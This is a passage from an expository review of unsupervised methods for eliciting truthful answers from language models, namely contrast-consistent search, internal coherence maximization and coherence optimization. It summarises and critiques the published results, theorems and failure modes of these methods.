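The trained probe's answer is "Yes" if p(x⁺) is larger than p(x⁻). Because a consistent labeling and its reverse fit the rule equally well, someone still has to decide which side means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both versions and reported the better one. They also suggested a way to decide without labels. If two statements fall on opposite sides, one is true and one is false, so the statement that joins them with "and" must be false. The side where that joined statement falls is then the "false" side.

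### What Burns and colleagues found

They tested CCS on six language models, all small by today's standards, and ten sets of questions on subjects such as film reviews, news topics and common sense. One of the six, T0, had trained on nine of the ten sets, so they left it out of the averages:

| Method | Uses correct answers? | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the language model | No | 67.2% |
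| CCS | No | 71.2% |
| A probe trained on correct answers | Yes | 83.7% |

A probe trained on one set of questions usually worked on the others too. For example, one trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy. This is fairly good evidence that the probe was not just detecting a quirk of one dataset.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" also reports a test meant to mislead the language models by putting absurd answers before each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy on its activations rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. But the other models were mostly unaffected by the absurd answers, and putting correct answers before the questions had similar effects. The added text may therefore have confused UnifiedQA rather than led it to give answers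 that its activations contradicted.

### Every labeling can reach zero loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss does not favour truth. Suppose the questions "Are cats mammals?", "Is 22 + 59 = 237?" and "Is grass green?" are each labeled "Yes" or "No" arbitrarily. If p(x⁺) = 1 and p(x⁻) = 0 for every question labeled "Yes", and these values are swapped for every question labeled "No", the loss is zero whether or not the labels are correct.

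| Labeling (cats, sum, grass) | p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, No, Yes (the truth) | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| Yes, Yes, Yes | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Yes, Yes, No | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |
| Yes, No, No | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 0 |
| No, Yes, Yes | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| No, Yes, No | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 0 |
| No, No, Yes | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 |
| No, No, No | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 |

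In every row, each question has one probability of 1 and one of 0. They add up to 1, so the consistency loss is zero, and the smaller is 0, so the confidence loss is also zero. Neither loss can be negative, so all eight labelings achieve the minimum. The same is true for any number of questions and any way of answering them. For example, a probe would also have zero loss if it assigned probability 1 to "Yes" when the question has an even number of letters and to "No" otherwise.

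Their second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. Given any probe and any labeling, there is another probe that has exactly the same loss and produces that labeling. The new probe replaces p with 1 − p for both texts of every question where the original probe disagrees with the labeling. For example, 0.8 and 0.3 become 0.2 and 0.7, and both sums differ from 1 by 0.1.

For this theorem, Farquhar and colleagues changed the confidence loss so that it treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike. Under the original loss, a probe that had to give every text the same probability would do best with 0.4 rather than 0.5. The argument doesn't need this change, though. Swapping the two probabilities, so that 0.8 and 0.3 become 0.3 and 0.8, reverses the answer but leaves even the original loss the same.

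### What a linear probe can learn

Farquhar and colleagues note that the theorems prove only that such probes exist. CCS trains a linear probe on activations, so a rival labeling matters only if some choice of weights produces it. This restriction might rule out most of the rivals.

With few questions, contrast-consistent search rules out almost no sets of answers. Suppose there are n questions, each with a "Yes" text and a "No" text, and each of the 2n texts gives a list of at least 2n activations. Suppose also that the only linear dependence among these lists comes from normalization. Write sᵢ for the weighted sum θ·φ of question i's "Yes" text and tᵢ for that of its "No" text. Normalization makes each activation sum to zero across the "Yes" texts and across the "No" texts, so s₁ + … + sₙ = 0 and t₁ + … + tₙ = 0. Under these assumptions, for any values of sᵢ and tᵢ that satisfy these two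 equations, some choice of weights produces those values.

For the labeling "Yes, No, Yes", the values s = (5, −10, 5) and t = (−5, 10, −5) each add up to zero. With b = 0, the probe gives the first question probabilities of 0.993 and 0.007, and its probabilities for the second are even closer to 0 and 1. The average loss is about 0.00003, and doubling all the weights reduces it further. The same works for any labeling that contains at least one "Yes" and one "No".

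"Yes, Yes, Yes" is impossible. The probe answers "Yes" only if sᵢ is larger than tᵢ, so the s values would need a larger sum than the t values, but both sums are zero. "No, No, No" is impossible for the same reason. Linearity and normalization together exclude these two labelings out of 2ⁿ, which leaves six of eight for three questions and 2^500 − 2 for 500 questions.

One of the two excluded labelings could be the right one. If the correct answer to every question is "Yes", normalization removes the difference between true and false along with the difference between "Yes" and "No". Less extreme imbalances also cause problems. Suppose that 90% of the answers are "Yes" and that some direction in the activations has the value 1 for true texts and −1 for false ones. The "Yes" texts then average 0.8, and subtracting this average leaves the true ones at 0.2 and the false ones at −1.8. *Ground-Truth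 Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* points out that Burns and colleagues used only balanced data and shows that unbalanced answers can make CCS fail. Someone who doesn't know the answers cannot easily check whether they are balanced.

Requiring the probe to be linear rules out a larger share of possible labelings when there is more data. A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 implies that, if the lists of activations point in random directions, a linear probe can produce about half of all labelings when there are twice as many lists as numbers in each list. The share falls quickly as more lists are added. Burns and colleagues trained on up to 600 questions per dataset, in about nine wordings each and with two answers per question. That makes up to about 10,800 lists, and T5's lists have 1,024 numbers each. A linear probe with a low loss on that much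 data has probably found something that the language model really represents, though not necessarily truth.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding distractions to the texts. Their main language model was the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. They trained each kind of probe 50 times from different random starting points. They compared CCS with two standard methods that also use no labels. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the direction along which data vary most, and k-means sorts data into groups of similar items. They applied both to the difference between the activations of the two texts in each pair.

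In one experiment, each text contained a film review and a claim that it was positive or negative. CCS, PCA and k-means were all good at telling which claims were right. The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of half the texts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest, giving both texts in a pair the same word. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. PCA and k-means sorted the texts by their last word instead, and so did many of the CCS probes, some perfectly.

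This is puzzling, because both texts in a pair end in the same word. A probe that simply detected "Banana" would give them the same probability and so have a high consistency loss. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain it by supposing that the language model also represents combinations of features. Consider a feature that is 1 for a text that says "positive" and ends in "Banana", or says "negative" and ends in "Shed":

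| Last word | Claim: "positive" | Claim: "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | 1 | 0 |
| Shed | 0 | 1 |

Each pair has one 1 and one 0, so both losses can be low. The feature averages ½ for both claims, so normalization does not remove the difference between them. The truth of the claim has the same form, with the review's real sentiment in place of the last word. It is 1 if "positive" goes with a positive review or "negative" with a negative one. The two features can have equally low loss, and training finds the *salient* one, which the activations represent more strongly.

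A real dataset is unlikely to have "Banana" added to it by accident, so the next experiment added the opinion of a fictional expert called Alice to the texts. In a random half of them she thought the review was positive, and in the rest she thought it was negative. All three methods then predicted Alice's opinion and did badly at predicting the sentiment of the review. With a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, mentioning her opinion once did not have this effect, but mentioning it five times did. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may not have been tracking anyone's beliefs, since a probe that only checked whether the claim matched the word after "Alice thinks it is" would have given the same answers.

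In a third experiment, the prompt only implied Alice's opinion. The task was to pick the topic of a short text, and the examples at the start showed Alice, who dislikes capitalism, answering correctly except when the topic was a company. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave her wrong answer, although they were accurate on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answer throughout. This result comes closest to the human simulator that worried Christiano and colleagues, but the evidence is weaker. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce it on three other language models, where Alice's stated opinion also had a smaller effect.

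Wording alone can also change the results. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the probes did better when the text began by asking for literal answers free of myths. Farquhar and colleagues argue that this shouldn't matter to a method that detects knowledge. They reported a less systematic effect in other language models, but Laurito and colleagues found the same pattern in Mistral-7B with a similar dataset:

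| Probe | Plain question | Asked to be literal | Same request, made to a "Professor Smith" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 66% | 73% | 76% |
| PCA | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| Trained on correct answers | 81% | 81% | 81% |

The last row shows that the activations contained the answers equally well in all three cases. The wording changed only how easily a method without labels could find them, and someone who didn't already know the answers would not know which wording to trust.

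### Why simpler methods do as well

According to Farquhar and colleagues, Scott Emmons pointed out in 2023 that PCA is 97–98% as effective as CCS in Burns and colleagues' results. Farquhar and colleagues also found that the two methods agreed on more questions than two independent methods of the same accuracy would, and concluded that the consistency rule has little effect.

That seems a little too strong, because PCA also uses the rule when researchers apply it to contrast pairs. Let X and Y be the values of a "Yes" text and its partner along some direction in the activations. Normalization makes both average zero, so the variance of their difference is

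Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

where E means the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when the values are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last is large when the two values have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. PCA looks for the direction with the largest total, so it rewards both. The contrast pairs therefore seem to do most of the work, and the special loss adds little.

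*Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) tested several losses on five datasets. CCS averaged 71.1% accuracy and PCA 73.1%. A new loss that directly rewards a large gap between the two texts and penalizes a midpoint far from zero reached 75.6%, but the researchers needed correct answers to balance the reward against the penalty. Probes with random weights averaged 63.9%, which makes the 71.1% for CCS look less impressive.

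Fry and colleagues also advise against reading the probe's outputs as probabilities. On one dataset, CCS gave much more confident outputs for activations from one part of UnifiedQA than from another, but its accuracy was 52% on the first part and 98% on the second.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained CCS probes with each of the two losses alone. On film reviews, the full method was right 87% of the time, the confidence loss alone 81%, and the consistency loss alone 60%. On four other datasets, the confidence loss alone came within three points of the full method, while the consistency loss got between 64% and 70%. They found that the confidence loss pulls the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. So the consistency loss, which expresses a law of logic, hardly works by itself, and the confidence loss works by finding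 whatever is salient.

### Removing the distraction

Laurito and colleagues' remedy, *cluster normalization*, changes the third step of the method. They average the activations of the two texts in each pair, which keeps what the texts share, such as the last word, and cancels what differs. They then group pairs with similar averages and normalize each group separately. If one group contains all the "Banana" pairs, the distracting feature in the table above is 1 for every "positive" text in that group and 0 for every "negative" one, so subtracting the group's "positive" and "negative" averages from the matching texts removes it.

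On Mistral-7B, they measured the accuracy on the reviews with and without this change:

| Distraction | Method | Ordinary normalization | Cluster normalization | Probe trained on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | PCA | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's stated opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% | 85% |

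Cluster normalization did not change the effect of wording, and Laurito and colleagues say that it cannot separate general knowledge from a character's simulated knowledge.

The method could also remove the difference between true and false claims. Both texts in a pair contain the same review, so their average may reflect whether the review is positive. If the groups were "positive reviews" and "negative reviews", every "positive" claim in the first group would be true, and subtracting each group's averages would remove that difference. Laurito and colleagues assume that a pair's average contains no information about the answer. They write that this seems to hold in practice but may need more study.

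Schouten and Bloem look for all the consistent directions instead of just one. In one version of their method, they keep only the last term of the variance formula above, −2E[XY], and rank the directions by how large it is. If one direction ranks far above the rest, the contrast pairs probably isolate a single feature, though it need not be truth. If several stand out, the pairs may not isolate a single feature. On COPA, a test that asks for the likelier cause or effect of an event, CCS did little better than guessing. The top direction distinguished pleasant events from unpleasant ones, while the second predicted the right answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best of their 30 CCS probes. They had to read the examples and use the correct answers to find this out.

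Other researchers still use the original losses. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) adds measures of how robust the probe's results are, but it still treats the probe's output as the language model's own estimate of whether a statement is true. Fry and colleagues' results are a reason to be careful about that. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) instead describes a method that averages the differences between activations over fifty labeled examples, with no training. This avoids the distractions if the labels are right, but people must already know some of the answers. In Canavan and colleagues' stress tests, methods that learn from labels for easy questions were not reliable on harder ones either.

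### Whether few features are like truth

Burns and colleagues claimed that few features of a language model are likely to be consistent across negations, not that logic alone picks out the truth. In *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, Burns is willing to rely on structure that language models happen to have, rather than require a method that works in the worst case. The theorems do not refute this, because most of the 2ⁿ labelings correspond to nothing that a language model represents. If only a handful of features passed the test, people could list them and look for the one that is truth.

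Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list of truth-like features is short. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and each of these sets of beliefs may be consistent. They don't count such features, so this is only a reasonable guess. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, called the research promising but thought people were too excited about its results. Farquhar and colleagues report that he built several different probes with low loss and high accuracy, so even truth-like features are not unique.

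Schouten and Bloem's rankings suggest that the number of directions that stand out depends on the data. One clearly did on Amazon reviews, and two did on COPA. A short list of features would be very useful if they disagreed about questions that people can answer, because three well-chosen answers could be enough to pick one feature out of eight.

More rules of logic would not separate the truth from the answers of a human simulator. For example, a careful person's beliefs also obey the rule about "and" that Burns and colleagues suggested for telling true from false.

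## Internal coherence maximization: letting a language model label its own data

Contrast-consistent search can settle on any salient feature that gives a statement and its negation opposite labels. Wen and colleagues tried to narrow the choice by also requiring that the labels help predict one another. Their algorithm, *internal coherence maximization* (ICM), puts labeled examples into a base model's prompt instead of reading its activations, and searches for the set of labels in which the model can best predict each label from the others. They then fine-tune the base model on those labels.

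### How ICM scores a labeling

Each item is a claim, such as "this solution to the maths problem is correct", followed by the words "I think this claim is". The base model gives a probability to "True" and to "False" as the next word. For N labeled claims, *mutual predictability* is

P = ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N

where pᵢ is the probability that the base model gives to claim i's label when its prompt contains all the other claims and their labels. P is zero if every label is certain given the rest, and negative otherwise.

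This rules out most of the labelings that could satisfy contrast-consistent search. If someone labels 100 claims by tossing coins, the labels have no pattern, so the base model can only give each one a probability of about 0.5, and P is about −69. If the labels follow a pattern that the base model picks up, and it gives each one a probability of 0.9, P is about −10.5.

The second part of the score, I, counts the pairs of labels that break a constraint. For questions with several suggested answers, the constraint is that two different answers cannot both be true. For comparisons, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be true. The full score is

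U = α·P − I

where α sets the weight of predictability relative to consistency.

Here is an invented example with two questions and two answers to each, where exactly one answer to each question is true:

| Claim | By correctness | By style | All true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Australia is Canberra. | True | False | True |
| The capital of Australia is Sydney, the famous harbour city. | False | True | True |
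| A spider has eight legs, as a scorpion does. | True | True | True |
| A spider has six legs. | False | False | True |
| Probability of each label, given the others | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| P | −0.89 | −0.42 | −0.21 |

The middle labeling goes by style, calling an answer true if it adds a detail. "All true" has the best P, because a prompt in which every label is "True" makes another "True" very likely, but it breaks the constraint for both questions. The other two labelings satisfy the constraint, and the style labeling wins although half of its labels are wrong. The correct labeling would win if the base model picked up correctness from the examples more readily than style. Canavan and colleagues warn that in real data something other than truth may well be more salient.

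Under the weaker rule that two answers cannot both be true, labeling every answer false would also be allowed. That labeling could be as predictable as labeling every answer true, so it could get the highest score.

The penalty for contradictions is also weak. Wen and colleagues start with α = 50 and sometimes reduce it to 30 or 20. Their formula counts each contradiction twice, once from each side, so I is 4 for "all true". With α = 50, U is about −45 for correctness, −21 for style and −14 for "all true", so "all true" still scores highest. It stays narrowly ahead even with α = 20. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing U left many contradictions, so their search also removes them directly.

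### The search

With thousands of claims, no computer could score every labeling. ICM builds one up gradually:

1. It picks eight claims at random, labels them at random, and fixes any contradictions.
2. It picks another claim, or one it has already labeled. Unlabeled claims that share a constraint with labeled ones are 100 times as likely to be picked.
3. It gives the claim whichever label the base model predicts from the current labels.
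4. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries every consistent combination for the two claims and chooses the one with the highest U.
5. It keeps the change if U has risen. If U has fallen by d, it keeps the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T = 10 ÷ (1 + 0.99 ln n) at step n.

As T falls, the search becomes less likely to keep labels that lower U. A new label that the base model predicts at 0.9 contributes 50 × ln 0.9, or −5.3, to U. If it leaves the other labels as predictable as before, the search keeps it 59% of the time at the first step and under 2% of the time at the thousandth. Labels that the base model predicts with near certainty lower U much less, so the search tends to accept them first.

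Step 4 comes before step 5 so that when a correct new label clashes with a wrong old one, the search can change the old label instead of rejecting the new one. This is a form of belief repair in which the base model's probabilities determine which belief to give up.

The base model does little better than guessing if the search starts with no random labels, because it has no examples of the task, and the search often gets stuck if every claim starts with a random label. But the search can recover from a bad start. When Wen and colleagues began with only wrong labels on one dataset, the final accuracy fell moderately. A labeling and its exact reverse fit equally well in contrast-consistent search, but they get different scores here because the base model already has some idea of what "True" means.

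### What Wen and colleagues found

They tested ICM on base models from Meta's Llama 3.1 family. Besides TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions, they used GSM8K, which contains proposed solutions to school maths problems, and Alpaca, in which the task is to judge which of two chatbot replies is more helpful and harmless. The table gives the accuracy after fine-tuning on each kind of label, and the accuracy of the best probe from contrast-consistent search (CCS):

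| Task | ICM's labels | Correct labels | GPT-4o's labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's judgments) | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Author's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% | not tested |

Without examples, the base models scored 48% on GSM8K, 60% on TruthfulQA and 50% on Alpaca. On the gender task, people's judgments were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate, while ICM scored about 20 points higher.

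ICM's labels worked better as examples than equally accurate labels with randomly placed errors. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels are closer to the base model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's errors probably follow that understanding too, which makes them harder to notice than random ones.

Removing the consistency rule made little difference on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca it almost always led the search to give every example the same label. Wen and colleagues concluded that mutual predictability accounts for most of the method's performance and that consistency mainly prevents that outcome.

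The researchers also built a task that ICM could not solve. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and they defined that poem as the better one. ICM did no better than guessing, because a base model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. No method could have found this preference without labels, since the data contain no evidence of it.

#### Training a chatbot

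Developers often train a chatbot with a *reward model*, a program that scores its replies. Wen and colleagues used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies with the Claude 4 Sonnet base model, trained a reward model on these labels, and then trained a chatbot to score well with it. The examples were too long to fit many into one prompt, so the team instead split the data into parts, fine-tuned the base model on all but one part, and used the fine-tuned model to relabel the remaining part.

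Another reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, gave the chatbot about the same average score as one trained in the same way from human labels of the quality Anthropic uses for its products. The chatbot scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. These scores measure quality by that reward model's standards.

RewardBench tests the reward models directly against known answers. ICM's average accuracy on it rose from 69% with Claude 3.5 Haiku to 79% with Claude 4 Sonnet. ICM was slightly more accurate than 5,000 human labels with Haiku, the weaker model, but less accurate with Sonnet. *Unsupervised Elicitation* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), which announced the method, had reported only the Haiku comparison. Wen and colleagues still expect methods without human labels to outperform human labelling once language models are far better than people at the tasks in question.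 They may be right, but in this comparison human labels helped the more capable model more than ICM did.

### Simpler methods do nearly as well

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested which parts of ICM mattered. They first tried prompts containing a few examples with random labels, which closed between 53% and 93% of the gap between the base model's performance with no examples and with many correctly labeled ones. On Alpaca, a single randomly labeled example came within one point of the best result from correctly labeled examples. The random labels carried no information, so the examples must have helped by showing what the task was and what an answer looks like.

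They then tried *bootstrapping*. The base model labeled some claims without examples, and each round's labels became the examples for the next. After each round, they enforced consistency by marking the highest-scoring answer true and any answers that contradicted it false. This closed 83–100% of the gap with prompts and 91–99% with fine-tuning.

Bootstrapping never computes mutual predictability but probably increases it, because each label is based on earlier ones. So the results show that ICM's elaborate search for mutual predictability adds little on these datasets, but not that predictability is irrelevant. In a comment on Wen and colleagues' announcement, the follow-up's mentor reported becoming more sceptical that mutual predictability was responsible for ICM's performance.

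Shrivastava and colleagues found other problems:

- *Reproduction.* They ran the published code with settings that Wen and colleagues confirmed. On Alpaca, the labels reached about 75% accuracy, then collapsed to about 46% before the program had labeled all 256 examples. On the gender task, accuracy rose to about 65% and drifted down to 60%. Other researchers told them of similar trouble. Stopping at the peak would have given better results, but someone without the correct answers cannot see the peak.
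- *Cost.* To check one new label, ICM must run the base model once for every label it already has. Labeling n claims therefore takes at least about n²/2 runs, which is 33,000 for 256 claims and 3.3 million for 2,560. Labeling 256 examples with the 70-billion-parameter Llama took hours on four high-end chips, while bootstrapping labeled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.
- *Leaked answers.* For TruthfulQA, the constraint in the code is based on the correct labels. Answers to a question must get the same label if their correct labels are the same, and opposite labels if they are not.
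- *A stray space.* The prompts ended in a space, which may have lowered the base models' scores. After a final space, Llama models tend to predict a number. Without it, the scores rose, more so with randomly labeled examples than with none.

One of their examples shows the leak clearly. It asks for the biggest European city that does not host its national government. The suggested answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, all labeled false. A rule that two answers cannot both be true would leave five of the 16 possible labelings, but the rule in the code leaves only "all true" and "all false". A base model that knows London is a capital then labels Saint Petersburg correctly without knowing anything about it. "All true" is also self-contradictory, so its labels are harder to predict. ICM's 91% on TruthfulQA is therefore partly due to the answer key.

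The gender result also shrank. Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75% from the base model with no examples, where Wen and colleagues had reported about 65%. Shrivastava and colleagues aren't sure why, though the prompt may be part of the reason. The base model still beats people by a wide margin, but even many correct examples raised its score only to about 78%, which left ICM little room to improve it.

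Increasing the training set from 2,000 to about 30,000 examples improved the results of fine-tuning on correct labels by about 10 points. The simpler methods, which don't use correct labels, mostly gained nothing, and some fell to near 50%. Nobody has tested ICM at that size. Shrivastava and colleagues explain that a large set of correct labels probably teaches a base model something new, whereas these methods can only draw out what it already knows.

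### Why coherent answers might be true

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, try to explain why such methods work at all. They define the coherence of a set of answers as

log₂ p(first answer) + log₂ p(second, given the first) + log₂ p(third, given the first two) + …

where the probabilities come from a base model. By the rules of probability, this sum is the logarithm of the probability of the whole set, so the most coherent set of answers is simply the one that the base model considers most probable as a whole. ICM's mutual predictability differs because it predicts each answer from all the others, including later ones.

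Qiu and colleagues illustrate coherence with an example about sauces. Suppose 30% of people have mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and nobody has it on only one. The other 70% split evenly between four combinations of mustard or something else on burgers and ketchup or something else on fries, so each combination has 17.5%. Mayonnaise is not the most common answer to either question alone, since 35% of people choose mustard for burgers and 35% choose ketchup for fries. But mayonnaise on both is the most probable pair, so it is the most coherent.

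If we change the numbers, the two scores disagree:

| Share who have mayonnaise on both | Answers | Coherence | Mutual predictability (in bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Mayonnaise on both | −1.7 | 0 |
| 30% | Mustard and ketchup | −2.5 | −2 |
| 10% | Mayonnaise on both | −3.3 | 0 |
| 10% | Mustard and ketchup | −2.2 | −2 |

When only 10% have mayonnaise on both, the four other combinations have 22.5% each and are more coherent. ICM's score is still higher for mayonnaise on both, because mayonnaise on one predicts mayonnaise on the other with certainty. Similarly, each claim in a conspiracy theory can follow easily from the rest even though few people believe the whole theory. Qiu and colleagues expect the two scores to agree when there are many questions and each extra answer does little to improve the prediction of the others.

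The negative of the coherence is the number of bits needed to describe the set of answers in a code based on the base model, so maximizing coherence selects the answers with the shortest description. When people use simplicity to choose between "green" and "grue", the winner depends on the language in which they write the descriptions. Here the base model serves as the language, so its training determines which answers have the shortest description.

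#### The theorem

Theorem 5.5 concerns someone who knows the correct answers to N randomly drawn questions and wants answers to all the questions. She picks the set of answers that does best on the known ones after subtracting a penalty, which grows with the length of the set's description under a prior. With probability at least 1 − δ, the accuracy of her choice is at least roughly

A − √(2L/N) − √(2/(NL)) · (H + KL)

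The symbols are:

- L is log₂(1/δ).
- A is the average accuracy of sets of answers drawn from some distribution Q.
- H is the entropy of Q, a measure of how spread out it is.
- KL measures how badly the prior predicts answers drawn from Q.

Qiu and colleagues write H with a plus sign, but their proof implies a minus. The sign does not affect their conclusion, because H does not depend on the prior. If Q is the process that generates the correct answers, the guarantee is strongest for the prior closest to Q. They argue that a base model is the closest available prior because it has trained on the most data.

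The theorem makes the strong assumption that L is much larger than the description length of the answers. Suppose there are 1,000 yes-no questions and the base model gives each answer a probability of 0.9. The description then takes 152 bits. If L is ten times that, √(2L/N) alone is at least 1 until N exceeds 3,040, so the theorem guarantees nothing until people have drawn and checked more than three times as many answers as there are questions.

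As Qiu and colleagues acknowledge, a method with the best guaranteed minimum may not do best in practice, and they have not compared theirs with other kinds of penalty.

A more serious gap is that ICM uses no known answers. Qiu and colleagues conjecture, with a heuristic argument, that the base model's training data take their place, so that maximizing coherence alone is roughly equivalent to maximizing it with known answers.

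#### When the theory predicts failure

According to Qiu and colleagues, the method needs a prior that is "substantially truthful". The correct set of answers must be more probable than the average set drawn from the prior, though the correct answer to any one question need not be the most probable. Otherwise, they expect the search to find a coherent but false set.

This condition is not enough to identify the correct set of answers when nobody has checked any of them. Suppose a base model gives the correct set a probability of 0.05, a popular set of misconceptions 0.2, and 1,000 other sets 0.00075 each. The correct set takes 4.3 bits to describe and the average set 8.5, so the condition holds. But the misconceptions are four times as probable as the correct set, so they are the most coherent. Checking a few answers on which the two sets differ would correct this.

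The theory also predicts that the method will work less well on subjects that are rare in the training data, because the prior is a poor guide to the correct answers there.

Some of Qiu and colleagues' experiments support a link between coherence and truth. They asked GPT-5 for honest solutions to maths problems and for wrong but convincing ones, and scored both with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model. Qwen3-0.6B gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it judged solutions one at a time. But honest solutions to related problems raised one another's probabilities more than deceptive ones did. This is encouraging because Qwen3-0.6B was far too weak to check the maths. Qiu and colleagues go further and claim that being plausible across many related questions is equivalent to being truthful. This does not follow, because someone with a consistent but mistaken view would also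 be plausible across many questions.

In another experiment, a Llama model with a billion parameters repeatedly revised its answers to 100 maths problems, each time using some of its current answers as examples. Its average accuracy rose from 25% to 36% over 40 rounds. The best round of each run averaged 46%, so later rounds undid some of the gains. Qiu and colleagues recommend stopping early, but knowing when to stop requires some way to check the answers.

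They also had Claude 3.5 Haiku revise its answers to 12 scientific and 4 emotional questions for 2,048 rounds. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, and photosynthesis became "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". They describe this setup as lightly cherry-picked, and two other setups gave less consistent results. It still illustrates how answers can become more coherent by converging on a single voice, whether or not that voice suits the questions.

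### Moral judgments

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied ICM to four small and medium-sized base models. One dataset, the Norm Bank, collects ordinary people's judgments about everyday conduct, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. ICM's labels agreed with these judgments at least 81% of the time for every base model, more often than the chatbot versions of the same models did.

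On ETHICS, a set of scenarios sorted by moral theory, the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model rose from 67% to 96% on commonsense morality, but only from 49% to 60% on utilitarian comparisons of how pleasant two situations are.

These results show that base models have absorbed common moral opinions and that ICM can bring them out. They are weaker evidence that ICM finds correct ones, because the answer key also records opinions. The answer key for ETHICS came from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain.

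A third test used statements that a group of people has, or should have, a particular human right, covering 213 groups and 38 rights. The base models failed to affirm a right in 12% of cases, the chatbots in 10%, and ICM in 4%. But labeling every statement "true" would have scored perfectly. ICM's best-known flaw is that mutual predictability tends to favour giving everything the same label, so this test can't distinguish moral insight from that flaw.

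Qiu and colleagues argue that coherence can correct moral errors too. In their example, people came to see slavery as wrong because it clashed with the principle of universal human rights. But people could also remove the clash by denying that the rights were universal, as defenders of slavery did. As with the black swan, coherence does not determine which belief to drop.

Different groups can also hold different values that are each coherent. The thesis *Internal Coherence Maximization for Unsupervised Persona-Conditioned Value Specification in Pluralistic Alignment* uses ICM to construct separate sets of examples for groups that prefer different answers. Because the same algorithm can support several moral outlooks, people have to decide by other means which one a language model should follow.

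## What label-free methods pick when something else stands out more than truth

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) and internal coherence maximization (ICM) have both done well on standard test data. According to Canavan and colleagues, such data often have convenient properties that real tasks lack: nothing is more salient than truth, about half the statements are true, and every question has an answer that the language model could know. They built datasets without these properties and ran a range of methods on them to find out how much this matters.

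### The methods and the tests

They used two base models from Meta's Llama 3.1 family, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Both are weak by current standards, and both had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The methods were:

- *Prompting.* The base model judges each claim after seeing no examples, randomly labeled examples, or examples that it labeled itself in earlier rounds (bootstrapping). Its score for a claim is the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False".
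- *Probes without labels.* These are CCS, principal component analysis (PCA), and probes with random weights.
- *Easy-to-hard probes.* Researchers train a probe on labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then apply it to a harder task.
- *Ceilings.* For comparison, some prompts and probes use the correct labels for the task itself.

Bootstrapping replaced ICM because it takes much less compute and is about as accurate. The answer key was used to choose which layer of the language model the label-free probes read and which side of each probe meant "true". Someone without correct answers would not have this help, so the results probably understate the probes' failures.

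| Data | Task | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | Say which of two solutions is right | One solution, chosen at random, has a professor's endorsement, extra punctuation or a changed tense |
| Political statements (LIAR) | Say whether a statement is accurate | Statements also lean left or right, which is unrelated to their accuracy |
| Comments on news sites | Say whether a comment is sexually explicit | Comments may also be toxic |
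| GSM8K, unbalanced | Say whether a solution is right | Between 0% and 100% of the training solutions are right |
| Computer commands (Ctrl-Z) | Tell safe sequences from malicious ones | 50%, 99% or 100% of the training sequences are safe |
| GSM8K mixed with political opinions | Be confident about maths and unsure about politics | The opinions have no correct answer |

### A professor's opinion

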